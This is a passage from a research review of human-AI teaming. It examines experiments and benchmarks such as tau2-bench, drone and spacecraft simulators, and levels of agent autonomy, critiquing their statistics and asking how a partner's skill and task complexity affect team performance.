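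Other evidence is mixed. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams did worse when a human expert secretly controlled their supposed AI teammate, but the difference was not significant on easy tasks.

### When the AI is only as good as a person

For *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams* (2023), Bennett, Hedley and colleagues at the University of Newcastle in Australia built agents that were about as good as people. They used a game similar to Pong, in which two players move paddles to keep balls from falling off the screen, and compared 63 pairs of people with 288 pairs of a person and an agent. The agents' miss rates imitated the human average, from about 5% with one ball per player to 65% with nine. The agents did not adjust to each partner, so a weak player had a relatively strong teammate and a strong player had a relatively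 weak one.

The two players in each pair played separately, competed or worked together, depending on the round. Overall, human pairs missed about five percentage points fewer balls than mixed pairs. They also benefited more from cooperating. Human pairs missed 5.3 points fewer balls when they worked together than when they competed, while the difference for mixed pairs was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

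The people in the mixed pairs were seven years older on average, which could matter in a fast game. Bennett and colleagues also used a measure that takes each player's own ability into account:

C = p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub> − p<sub>AB</sub>

Here p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the shares of balls that the two players miss when playing alone, and p<sub>AB</sub> is the share they miss as a pair. If each misses 40% alone, and both try for every ball independently, they should miss 16% together. If they miss 25% instead, C is −0.09.

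Both kinds of pair scored below zero on average, which is not very surprising because the benchmark gives every ball two chances of being hit, even though each player now has twice as many balls to watch. Human pairs scored 0.055 higher than the other pairs, and this difference is more informative than the negative averages.

In *The Relationship Between Teaming Behaviours and Joint Capacity of Hybrid Human-Machine Teams*, Hedley, Bennett and colleagues (2023) used the recorded paddle movements to look for the reason. Two people playing together tended to divide the screen between them. Human-machine pairs did this less and more often moved in step, so both players were more likely to go for the same ball. In both kinds of pair, players who kept further apart did better.

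The agents mostly reacted to the balls and ignored what their partner was doing. One version avoided the person's position during cooperation, but this made no meaningful difference to the results. Telling people their partner was a machine made no difference either. The players could not talk, so the human pairs must have worked out how to share the screen by watching each other.

### More ability, more communication or more practice?

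In the console game, weak teams lost more than skilled teams even though their AI already played better than most people, which suggests that a more capable agent would not be enough to help them. In the Pong study, an agent was a worse partner than a person of equal ability. The agent's own skill at the task still matters, however. The synthetic drone pilot flew worse than a novice when it worked with people, and its crews might have done better if it had flown well.

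The main evidence for a more communicative agent comes from the rescue advisers and the expert drone pilot. The advisers did no taskwork, so any help they gave must have come through communication. But they joined complete teams, whereas the AI in the console game replaced a person who could anticipate the other players' moves. This difference might explain why the advisers helped weak teams and the console-game AI hurt them, even if communication played no part.

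Practice may also help, since the losses in the console game were largest at first. But the drone crews had up to 200 minutes with the synthetic pilot and got worse. Perhaps practice helps people adjust to a partner that behaves oddly but consistently, and does little if the partner sometimes stops responding. None of these experiments varied how much practice weak and strong teams had with the same agent, so they don't test whether weak teams need more.

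Strong teams may mainly need an AI that doesn't disrupt what already works. They did no worse in the console game, and may have done slightly worse with an AI adviser in the rescue missions. But nobody tested whether an adviser that interrupted them less would have helped.

It is also unclear which weakness the rescue advisers made up for. The teams they helped were low on both taskwork and teamwork potential, and the comparison of advisers left out every team that was low on only one. Skilled players who communicate badly might need reminders to share what they know, while beginners who work well together might need the task explained.

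## Where do AI teammates fall short as tasks get harder?

A human-AI team can fail at a harder task in two ways. The agent may make a mistake in a long chain of steps, as it might working alone, or it may fail to coordinate with its partner. A more capable model should help with the first problem but may do little for the second. The evidence comes from simulator experiments with people and from tests in which an agent helps a simulated user.

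### Three pilots in one spacecraft

The experiment in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* put three pilots in a virtual spacecraft. One steered left and right, one steered up and down, and one controlled the speed. Each had a different view. On every flight they had to pass through 15 rings. The first five were 2.5 times as wide as the spacecraft, the next five twice as wide, and the last five 1.5 times as wide.

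Ten teams had three people. In another 12, two people flew with "Alice", who controlled the speed. They were told that Alice was a state-of-the-art AI, but she was an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer. Every team flew three sessions, at least a day apart.

The all-human teams passed more rings overall, and the table shows how clear their advantage was. F compares the difference between the two kinds of team with the variation among teams of the same kind, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

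| Rings counted | F(1, 20) | p |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.3 | 0.0001 |
| Easy | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Intermediate | 5.7 | 0.027 |
| Hard | 4.4 | 0.049 |
| First session | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| Second session | 11.3 | 0.003 |
| Third session | 14.3 | 0.001 |

The researchers, Yinuo Qin, Richard Lee and Paul Sajda, conclude that an AI teammate does more harm as a task gets harder. But the design of the flights could produce this pattern by itself. A flight ended as soon as the team hit or missed a ring, so a team reached the hard rings only if it had passed the ten before them. Suppose one team passes any ring 95% of the time and another passes any ring 90% of the time, whatever its size. On an average flight, they would pass this many:

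| Rings | Team with 95% | Team with 90% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Middle five | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Last five | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The gap doubles even though the last rings are no harder than the first. To show that difficulty matters, the researchers would have to compare how often each team passed the hard rings it reached.

The published F values are also hard to reconcile. Teams that pass more of the easy rings should also tend to pass more of the later ones. If so, the F for all rings can't exceed the sum of the F values for the three ring sizes. That sum is 10.7, but the F for all rings is 23.3. The analysis by ring size may have used a different measure from the analysis of the total.

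Experience did not close the gap between all-human teams and teams with Alice. Trust in Alice rose from session to session, and by the third session people rated her about as helpful as a human in the same role. But all-human teams had a significant advantage in the second and third sessions, and not in the first. Qin and colleagues suggest that all-human teams learn more from practice. However, neither kind of team improved significantly over the three sessions (p = 0.079 for all-human teams and 0.061 for teams with Alice), and the researchers report no test of whether one kind improved more.

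Alice was a skilled human, so weak software can't explain why the all-human teams did better. Their advantage is more likely to come from how often people corrected their course than from how much they talked. People who thought they were flying with an AI made far more corrections, although Alice used her own controls about as often as a human in her seat. Her teammates also talked less than members of all-human teams did, but that can't be the main reason, because the all-human teams' advantage was just as clear on flights where nobody was allowed to speak.

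That belief may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers ran the all-human teams in one phase of the experiment and Alice's teams in the next, instead of assigning people at random. They also excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams from the analysis, mostly because of technical faults, but only one of Alice's 13 teams. In the drone simulator, crews who were told that their human pilot was synthetic scored the same as other crews.

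### More ships to watch

In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues studied people working with real AI pilot software. The 27 participants, most of whom had never flown, sat in a mock aircraft cabin and surveyed enemy ships while the AI flew. Easier missions had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, while harder ones had 20 moving at 15 knots and a more complicated search route for the AI to follow.

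After each mission, participants answered one question about it, such as which area had held the most ships. They were right 79% of the time after easier missions and 61% after harder ones. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated harder missions 10 points higher for mental demand and 13 points higher for frustration, and rated their own success 16 points lower. Harder missions also took longer, and the aircraft suffered more damage.

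Some of this would happen even in a perfectly coordinated team, because 20 ships are harder to remember and avoid than 10. But the participants' frustration suggests a problem with coordination. They were most frustrated when the AI could refuse a requested course without giving a reason, and in interviews they blamed the lack of explanation. An AI that flew better but explained no more would probably have frustrated them too.

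Nobody flew with a human pilot, so the experiment can't show whether the AI fell further behind a person as the missions got harder. In another experiment, 24 people controlled several uncrewed vehicles in a simulated base-defence mission, with either a human or a machine teammate, at two levels of complexity. Teams performed equally well with either kind of teammate, although people communicated more with a human and trusted them more. Teams did better on every measure when the operator and teammate had separate roles than when the operator directed the teammate. But the comparison between human and machine teammates averages the results from both levels of complexity, so it can't show whether the machine was a worse teammate on the complex missions. With only 24 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

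### Talking a customer through a repair

Researchers can separate coordination from the rest of a task by running the same language-model agent with and without a partner. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with technical support for mobile phones. The agent can look up the customer's account and change settings on the phone company's side, but only the customer can operate the phone. Another language model plays the customer and uses a simulated phone.

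In one of the repairs, a customer named John Smith has had no service for hours. His phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The agent finds his account and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal. He checks his phone, which shows that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid. He tells the agent only about airplane mode and the missing signal, because it didn't ask about the SIM card.

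The agent has him turn off airplane mode, but there is still no signal. It then asks him to check the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells him to take it out and put it back in. The signal returns.

When the agent controls the phone itself, its first check reveals both faults, but when it has to work through the customer, it learns about the SIM card only after asking the right question. The simulated customer has instructions to reveal information gradually and to do one thing at a time, so unlike an expert crew member in the drone simulator, he can't be relied on to volunteer what he sees.

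Barres and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from April 2025 in both conditions. Each figure in the middle column below is the model's score with a customer plus the reported drop.

| Model | Guiding a customer | Controlling everything | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | about 52% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | 42% | about 67% | 25 points |

GPT-4.1 failed 48 out of 100 repairs when it controlled everything and 66 when it had to guide a customer. If every repair it failed alone would also fail with a customer, coordination caused the other 18 failures, or about 27% of the total. For o4-mini, the share is about 43%. o4-mini was better at repairs alone but lost more of them through coordination. Coordination is defined broadly here and includes finding out what was wrong, because only the agent working alone received a written summary of the problem.

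In a third condition, the agent received the correct list of actions and only had to guide the customer through them. Both models did better than when they had to work out the repair, and o4-mini improved more.

### When repairs get longer

Both models' success rates fell almost to zero when they worked with a customer on repairs that took more than seven actions. They did better alone, but their success rates also fell as repairs got longer. The gap between working alone and working with a customer shrank from 30–40 percentage points on short repairs to less than 20 on long ones.

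The smaller gap in long repairs shows that most of them would have failed even without a customer. If an agent working alone completes only 15% of them, having to guide a customer can't lower its success rate by more than 15 points, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that coordination matters less.

Longer repairs also tended to have more dependence between steps. Restoring phone service took 2.3 actions on average, repairing mobile data took 4.3, and repairing picture messages took 6. Picture messages need mobile data, which needs phone service, so an agent may have to fix the problems in the right order. The number of steps and the dependence between them are two of the dimensions in Wood's account of complexity, and the benchmark can't show which caused more failures.

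### The office administrator and the retired librarian

Barres and colleagues also varied the customer's skill. In some repairs, the language model played a 41-year-old office administrator who uses a phone every day, listens patiently, and confirms each instruction. In others, it played a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling, gets flustered, and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. In the rest, it had no description of the customer.

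The agents tended to do better with the office administrator than with the librarian. But they did no better with the customer who had no description than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse. A developer who leaves out the description and assumes the result represents an average user could therefore be badly wrong.

This comparison is limited evidence about the effect of skill. The librarian knows little about phones but is also anxious and interrupts, so either the lack of knowledge or the behavior could have caused the failures. Each repair was also paired with only one kind of customer, chosen at random. With 114 repairs, each kind got about 38, so a few unusually hard repairs in one group could account for much of any difference between groups. Barres and colleagues say that the benchmark does not explicitly model the gap between experts and novices. An expert helping a novice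 has to work out how the novice thinks the phone works and adapt the explanation, and the benchmark doesn't score that separately.

### From 34% to 99%

Models can now complete nearly all of the phone repairs. JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 lead Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent ranking, at 99.1% each, or one failure in 114 repairs. Another ranking, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

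Ten of the 114 repairs combine eight or nine faults, so a model that fails only one repair must complete at least nine of those ten. Its success rate can also differ by no more than about three percentage points from one kind of customer to another. In this test, better models have therefore overcome the earlier difficulties with long chains of steps and with guiding a simulated customer. The repairs are public, so developers may have trained their models on similar ones, which could account for some of the improvement.

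The simulated customers may also be too easy to work with. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) cites an experiment in which 451 people replaced the simulated customers in the original τ-bench, where the customer can only talk. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people and gave more complete information at the start. An agent that succeeds with a simulated librarian may still struggle with a real one who says "it's broken" and gets annoyed.

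Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, has released a successor, τ³-bench, that adds live voice conversations and, in *τ-Knowledge*, a simulated financial company whose agent must search a large collection of documents while helping a customer. Searching documents makes the agent's taskwork harder, and speech makes communication harder, but neither change tests whether the agent can adapt to a beginner.

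### Helping someone who is already moving

Current models do much worse when they have to watch a person work and speak up at the right moment. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 315 scenarios in which a simulated user cooks, does housework or changes phone settings. The AI sees what the user sees and can only give advice. At planned moments, the user asks a question, changes the plan or makes a mistake, such as forgetting a step or plating raw food.

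The best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, got only 53.5% of tasks finished in time, even though the limit was twice the length of a perfect run plus an allowance for the planned events. The models often got facts about the scene wrong or gave advice that the user couldn't act on.

They were also often too slow to prevent a mistake, because the simulated user keeps going while the AI prepares its answer. In the household tasks, walking one metre takes 1.2 seconds, so if an AI takes five seconds to answer, the user has walked another four metres and "turn left" may be wrong. The τ²-bench agents faced little of this dynamic complexity because the customer waited for each message.

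The 53.5% score doesn't separate coordination from the AI's other difficulties, such as seeing the scene correctly. But most of the failures would matter less if the AI could act directly. For example, an assistant that could take the pan off the stove wouldn't have to explain which pan it meant or wait for someone to react.

The simulated users have low, medium or high skill. Those with high skill plan ahead, while those with low skill often ask what to do next. The AI is told how fast a user likes to work and how often they want to be interrupted, but it has to infer their skill. Zheng and colleagues' measure of the quality of the AI's help agreed with people's preferences 78.5% of the time.

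They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by having it help simulated beginners in the kitchen. After 12 rounds of updates, the share of tasks it completed in time rose by 8.9 percentage points with the kind of simulated user it had trained with, but by only 3.3 points in a separate test where a different model played the user. Some of what it learned may have been specific to one simulated user, much as the self-play agents in Hanabi learned to play with copies of themselves.

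### The same task for an expert and a beginner

To measure the effect of a user's skill, a test should give the same task to users of different skill. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) does this with descriptions of an expert and a non-expert that fit any task. It combines each description with each task from τ²-bench and another benchmark, ToolSandbox, and changes nothing else. This avoids the main weakness of the comparison between the librarian and the office administrator.

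They also measure how quickly the agent makes progress, because an agent may succeed with both users but take much longer with the beginner. One of their measures is

progress per turn = p(T) / T

where p(T) is the share of the task's subgoals that the agent has achieved and T is the number of turns in the conversation it took to get there. If the agent completes everything in four turns with the expert and eight with the beginner, it scores 0.25 and 0.125, although its success rate is 100% with both. A related measure gives extra credit for early progress, which suits tasks where an early discovery makes the rest easier.

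Someone choosing an agent to work with beginners can't tell from these scores how reliable it is, because Chong and colleagues run each conversation several times and keep the best result. An agent that helps a beginner once and fails on every other attempt could score as well as one that always succeeds.

Other recent tests describe users' skill in more detail. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) simulates people at five levels, starting with a novice who knows facts and definitions but not how things work in practice. It also varies how people at each level decline to answer questions, which matters because an agent can't always learn someone's skill by asking. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) adds speech and lists the gap between experts and novices among what it tests.

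Language models simulate all of these users. A model simulating a beginner has to act as if it doesn't know how to repair a phone, so its mistakes may differ from a real beginner's, as with the simulated beginners in Overcooked.

### How complex a task can the agent finish alone?

The phone repairs cover a single kind of work, but Wang and colleagues collected agents' logs from many kinds. They define an agent's autonomy as the highest task complexity at which it still succeeds as often as the user requires. Suppose an agent completes 95% of tasks with one step, 88% with two, 81% with three and 70% with four. Its autonomy is 3 if the user requires 80% success, but only 1 if the user requires 90%.

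Agents succeeded much less often on more complex tasks, even in software engineering, where they do comparatively well and developers have focused their efforts. In most other fields, few tasks had more than six steps, so the logs provide little evidence of how agents would handle longer ones. The logs also come from both older and newer models, and the newer ones can probably complete longer tasks.

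Agents did best on self-contained work, such as analysing information or producing a document. They did worse when they had to find information or deal with other people, most noticeably on the simpler tasks. Coordination can evidently cause trouble even when a task has few steps. This finding rests on relatively little data, because agent benchmarks rarely test dealing with other people, although it is part of most jobs.

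When a task is too complex for the agent, Wang and colleagues recommend splitting it into parts that are simple enough. An agent that can't reliably write a whole machine-learning program, for example, may be able to write one loop of it. Because every part still has to be right, splitting helps only if someone checks each part before the next begins. That checking depends on the human partner's skill.

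### Does a partner's skill matter more on complex tasks?

Suppose the agent gets each part of a task right 80% of the time. Its partner checks every part, and whenever they notice a mistake, the agent tries that part once more with the same chance of success. An expert notices every mistake and a beginner notices half of them. The table shows how often the whole task succeeds.

| Parts in the task | Nobody checks | Beginner checks | Expert checks |
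|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% | 96% |
| 2 | 64% | 77% | 92% |
| 4 | 41% | 60% | 85% |

The expert's advantage over the beginner grows from 8 percentage points on one-part tasks to 25 on four-part tasks. Because skill and complexity interact, a designer could overestimate the beginner's results by testing the agent with both partners on one-part tasks but only with the expert on four-part tasks. If the designer assumed the gap stayed at 8 points, they would subtract it from the expert's 85% and predict 77% for the beginner, when the actual figure is 60%.

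Real tasks could show the opposite pattern. If a task becomes so complex that even the expert notices only half the mistakes, her advantage disappears. An agent that repeats its mistake on the second try would also make checking less valuable for both partners. Only an experiment that varies skill and complexity together can show which pattern holds for a given agent.

No experiment with people seems to have done this for AI teammates and reported the interaction. Experiments that vary complexity usually combine it with a different factor. Agbeyibor and colleagues combined it with the AI pilot's behaviour. Sadler, Lachter and colleagues (2024) at NASA had people supervise small drones over a wildfire, with and without an AI assistant, in emergencies of low and high complexity. Kim (2021) combined task complexity with two ways of communicating in 22 teams that worked with autonomous vehicles.

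τ²-bench varies both the customer's skill and the length of the repair, but Barres and colleagues report their effects separately. Combining them would leave little data, since only 18 of the repairs involve seven or more faults, or about six for each kind of customer. Chong and colleagues' method is better suited to the question because the expert and the beginner bring the agent the same tasks. Sorting those tasks by complexity would show whether the difference between the two users grows, though only for simulated users.

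## How much should the agent decide for itself?

A person who checks every step can make a weak agent much more reliable, but checking takes time, and people have less time to spare on harder tasks. Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this about how much the agent should decide for itself.

Researchers disagree about how much an agent should take on. Goldgof, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) describe computer security teams that receive far more alerts than they can handle and can't find enough skilled analysts. They propose language-model agents that learn the work from the analysts and take over part of it. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) instead holds that agents must leave complex or ambiguous decisions to human experts, because errors are more serious in such cases and because an agent that does more by itself is harder to follow.

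The two sides have different kinds of hard task in mind. By the accept-or-solve rule of Bansal and colleagues, the agent should make the decision unless the analyst is more accurate by enough to repay her effort. Suppose that takes a lead of more than five percentage points:

| Situation | Agent is right | Analyst is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine alert | 95% | 97% | Agent |
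| Ambiguous alert | 70% | 90% | Analyst |
| Ambiguous alert, overloaded analyst | 70% | 70% | Agent |
| Ambiguous alert, beginner | 70% | 65% | Agent |

Ambiguity favours leaving a decision to the analyst if it lowers the agent's accuracy more than hers. A flood of alerts lowers only the analyst's accuracy, so it favours letting the agent decide. When the stakes are high, a smaller lead in accuracy is enough to justify leaving the decision to the analyst, but a beginner may be less accurate than the agent.

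But the rule treats each decision separately. In a team, the person also has to keep working with an agent whose decisions they may not have seen.

### Moving blocks with a silent partner

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tests what happens when an agent gains autonomy but tells its partner no more than before. In the computer game used for the test, a person and a software agent each moved through nine rooms, collecting coloured blocks and delivering them in a set order. They couldn't see each other or any blocks outside the room they were in. The agent never made a mistake, and it reported only that it had finished a job.

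Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played once at each of four levels of autonomy.

| Level | The student decides | The agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every single action, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Which room to search and what to deliver | How to carry out short sequences of actions |
| 3 | Which colour to look for or deliver next | Also which room to search |
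| 4 | When to start | Everything else |

With each higher level of autonomy, the students gave fewer commands and found the agent less demanding to work with. They also became less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next. Johnson and colleagues call this opacity and predicted it would at some point outweigh the saved effort.

The evidence for such a point is mixed. Average completion times improved as autonomy increased and then got worse, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The researchers point out that 83% of the students were not at their fastest at level 4. But with four levels, chance alone would make that figure 75%, or 18 students instead of the 20 observed.

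The errors are more convincing. The agent blocked its partner's way into a room far more often at level 4 than at any other level. Level 4 was also almost the only level at which both players carried a block of the same colour, which wasted one player's trip. Teams lost ten blocks, five at level 4 and three at level 1, where the students had the most to do. The agent was idle for much less time at the higher levels, but the teams were not clearly faster.

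When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose level 3 and 17% chose level 4. They also preferred to play with the level 3 agent again. One described it as "automatic, but still have control".

Problems began when the agent started choosing its own next job without telling anyone. At level 4, it could have finished the whole task alone, but it could still get in its partner's way because they used the same doors and picked from the same blocks.

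The experiment didn't test a level 4 agent that announced its choices, so it can't show whether better communication would have solved the problem. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a second experiment that suggests what such an agent might say. Twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60% of what they said was about where blocks were or what someone had just done, such as picking one up. This share grew as the required order of the blocks became more complicated. The players could have finished without any of these messages, and the level 4 agent sent almost none.

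Johnson and Bradshaw's wider proposal, coactive design, is to build agents so that people can see what they are doing, predict what they will do and redirect them. Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, argue that this suits complex, fast-changing situations, while levels of autonomy fixed in advance suit simple, stable ones. They assessed the designs in workshops with military officers, using the case of a fighter aircraft with drone escorts, and report that the results largely fit the theory. But in their table, they rate coordination in complex situations as high with fixed levels and only medium with coactive design, which did better only on cost.

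### Four drones and one operator

The block-moving agent made no mistakes, so nobody had to catch any. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) tested autonomy with agents that did make mistakes. Each participant worked with four simulated drones that searched for soldiers and marked them on a map as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each five-minute mission, the participant chose a road without enemies for a convoy. Of the 41 people in the analysis, more than half had never flown a drone, and only 17% had more than five hours' experience.

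The drones always flew themselves and photographed what they found. The conditions differed in who labelled the photographs:

- **Manual:** the participant chose each label.
- **Advice:** the drone suggested a label, but the participant still had to enter one.
- **Consent:** the drone filled in the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone labelled and filed the photograph, and the participant could go back and change it.

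Everyone flew one mission in each condition. The drones overlooked two targets on every mission and got two labels wrong whenever they did the labelling.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong road chosen (of 41) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
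| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants identified significantly more targets under consent and veto than under the other two conditions, with less stress and a lower workload. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Advice saved little effort because people still had to study every photograph.

If each mission had 26 targets, which is one of the two counts the paper gives, drones working unsupervised would have labelled 22 correctly, or 85%. People who did all the labelling themselves scored about the same. With consent or veto, the team scored about four points higher, so these beginners did improve on the drones' work.

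They also left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected as autonomy increased, most of all under veto. In the study, people caught more wrong labels and chose the right road more often under advice than under consent. Rebensky and colleagues still recommend consent for this kind of mission, partly because they say it did best on both. People chose the wrong road only seven times in 164 missions, too few to show whether advice or consent is better for choosing roads.

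Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions. Participants took the most photographs themselves in the advice condition, and the researchers treat taking one's own photographs as a sign of distrust. But the researchers excluded six people with unusual trust ratings or photograph counts before the analysis, so the experiment is a weak test of how autonomy affects trust.

### An agent that changes its own level

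A designer can let the agent decide more in some situations and less in others, which is called adaptive autonomy. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) tested this with a game in which a person and a robot unpack deliveries in an office. Only the person can pick up documents, and only the robot can hand over the labels for them. Either can sort books or answer the doorbell, but the person sees only what is in front of them and may not notice the bell ringing.

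Fifty people each played three eight-minute rounds, ten with each of five versions of the robot. With no autonomy, the robot only followed commands. With low autonomy, it asked what to do when it ran into a problem or noticed something more urgent. With moderate autonomy, it suggested a step and waited for approval. With high autonomy, it acted and then told the person.

The adaptive version switched between these levels by fixed rules. If it was confident which colour of label the person needed, it brought that label; otherwise, it asked. The rules depended on how sure the robot was, how bad a failure would be, what the person seemed to be doing, whether the robot or the person could do the job better, and whether the person would have to change their plans, but not on how skilled the particular person was.

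| Robot's autonomy | Average score | Robot's messages per round | How people responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 0 | – |
| Low | 197 | 73 | Answered 27% |
| Moderate | 203 | 38 | Accepted 66% |
| High | 211 | 5 | Answered 15% |
| Adaptive | 220 | 21 | Accepted 42% |

The researchers conclude that teams performed best with the adaptive robot, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. Teams with the adaptive robot scored nine points higher on average than teams with the high-autonomy robot, while scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 36. An experiment would need roughly 250 people per version of the robot to reliably detect a difference that small.

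Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the high-autonomy and adaptive robots, which both answered the door without asking. Because they shared this behavior, the result shows that autonomy helped in a simple job but is little evidence about adaptation.

The low-autonomy robot sent a message about every seven seconds, and people ignored most of them because they were busy with their own work. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure may therefore get no answer when it most needs one. People also resented suggestions about their own next step. One complained that the robot had asked them to answer the door when they were already on their way.

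### Routine phases and irreversible steps

An agent that adjusts its autonomy to the situation must judge the situation correctly. A simpler approach is to fix its autonomy in advance for each phase of the work. *Adapt and Overcome* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2023) examines this approach in teams that respond to cyberattacks. In the study, 103 people judged ten written scenarios involving an AI teammate, and 22 of them also gave interviews. The paper concludes that teams can set an agent's autonomy according to how predictable a phase is and how closely it follows a formal process. For instance, an agent might collect records from infected computers without asking but wait for approval before shutting down a hospital's network.

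Kargarnovin and colleagues similarly conclude in their May 2026 review that people accept more autonomy in routine, predictable phases and want less when the work becomes uncertain, irreversible or full of difficult trade-offs. Their clearest evidence is the study by Hauptman and colleagues, so the review doesn't independently confirm that study. The study's participants judged scenarios without working with an agent, so their answers show what people would accept but not whether teams would do better that way.

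Uncertain steps and irreversible steps may need different treatment. An agent is often unsure whether to quarantine a suspicious email, but quarantining is easy to undo, so the agent can act first and let someone reverse the decision, as in the veto condition with the drones. Wiping a server can't be undone, so the agent needs consent beforehand. Even for reversible steps, a veto helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

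### What people like and what helps them

People don't always prefer the level of autonomy that gives the best results. In the frozen lake experiment, for example, they least liked the robot that took control. The office paper also describes an earlier field study in which people could choose how freely an agent switched their electricity tariff. Half raised its autonomy to a middle setting, the rest left it at the lowest, and nobody chose the highest.

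Trust can also be misleading. In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), people set up a simulated computer network with an AI teammate. The person connected the cables and the AI configured the devices. The AI explained its work in more detail in one round than in the other, and people rated it as more trustworthy and more competent when it explained less. But less explanation could leave people less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

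Designers still can't ignore preferences, because people may switch off an agent they dislike. Preferences may also reflect something a score leaves out. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a simulation in which teams decided which patients to treat first in a pandemic. People felt more engaged and in control when the AI advised them, or handled only the cases they passed to it, than when it made all the decisions. Full automation reduced the moral pressure they felt, which could be a bad sign if they remained responsible for the patients.

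### Who should change the level?

Some systems change how much they automate during a task, and either the system or the person can make the change. *Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of such systems. These systems improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.5 compared with fixed automation or manual control. Both figures are rough averages over very different tasks.

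How much a system helps seems to depend on what triggers the switch. Systems helped most when they responded to signs of strain in the operator and least when they responded to a drop in performance. In experiments that Johnson cites, performance triggers sometimes increased operators' workload, fatigue and anxiety. Under high stress, operators who could do the switching themselves worked more actively and felt more confident.

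Performance triggers are also a problem for beginners, who make the most mistakes. The system will take over from them most often, so they will get the least practice. Only two of the 35 studies tested how well people worked without help afterwards. One found no difference and the other a slight decline.

It is hard for a beginner to choose how much the agent should decide, because she needs to know how likely she and the agent each are to be right about this kind of case. Experience with the agent may not be enough to teach her how likely it is to be right. In one experiment that Kargarnovin and colleagues review, people overestimated their AI teammates and assumed that an AI good at one kind of problem would be good at others. They never fully learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even with repeated feedback.

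Explanations might help, but the right amount depends on the person's skill. Hauptman and colleagues cite a Minecraft experiment in which an AI teammate's explanations improved the performance of novices but not of experienced players. An explanation in the form of a complete decision tree, however, overwhelmed the novices.

A beginner can still tell when she is overloaded or has lost track of what the agent is doing, so she could be allowed to hand it more routine work or pause it at any time. Approving an irreversible step also requires telling the agent's right answers from its wrong ones, and an approver who can't do that may introduce more errors than she corrects. When a beginner is on duty, the rule "Ask before posting any entry above $10,000" may work better if the agent asks the head of department instead, which leaves its autonomy unchanged.

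None of these experiments compared beginners with experts at different levels of autonomy. Rebensky's participants were mostly beginners, and the block-moving and office experiments trained everyone before testing them. Usage records from coding agents can show how much autonomy experienced people grant, but not whether less experienced people should grant as much.

### What a handover costs

Every handover also takes time, because the person has to find out what the agent has done. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to catch up on an incident, and each decision she makes in place of the agent saves three minutes of later repairs. Taking over for one decision loses seven minutes, and she has to make at least four in a row to save time overall.

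This is a reason to set autonomy by phase, since a phase groups many similar decisions together. It also suggests that an agent should rarely change its level of autonomy during a phase. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a simulated driving system that switched control between the human and the AI only when the car was about to break a safety rule. It did better than either driving alone and avoided the instability that came with frequent switching. People also need to understand why control switches. In one study that Jessica Johnson describes, people wondered whether a system that kept changing modes was broken.

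Whether a handover saves time depends on the partner's skill. If an expert takes four minutes to catch up and then saves three minutes per decision, the handover saves time overall by the second decision. A beginner who takes 20 minutes to catch up and saves only one minute per decision would have to make more than 20 decisions before it did. An agent can reasonably hand a short, difficult stretch of work to the expert, but handing it to the beginner would probably slow the team down.

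## What does everyday use of AI agents show about expertise?

A company that runs an AI agent can see how hundreds of thousands of people, from beginners to experts, use it for their own work. Anthropic has published two studies of this kind about Claude Code, its agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands on a user's computer. The studies cover far more people than any laboratory experiment. But nobody assigned the users to tasks or withheld the agent from some of them, so the studies alone can't show how much the agent helped anyone.

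### How a model rated 400,000 sessions

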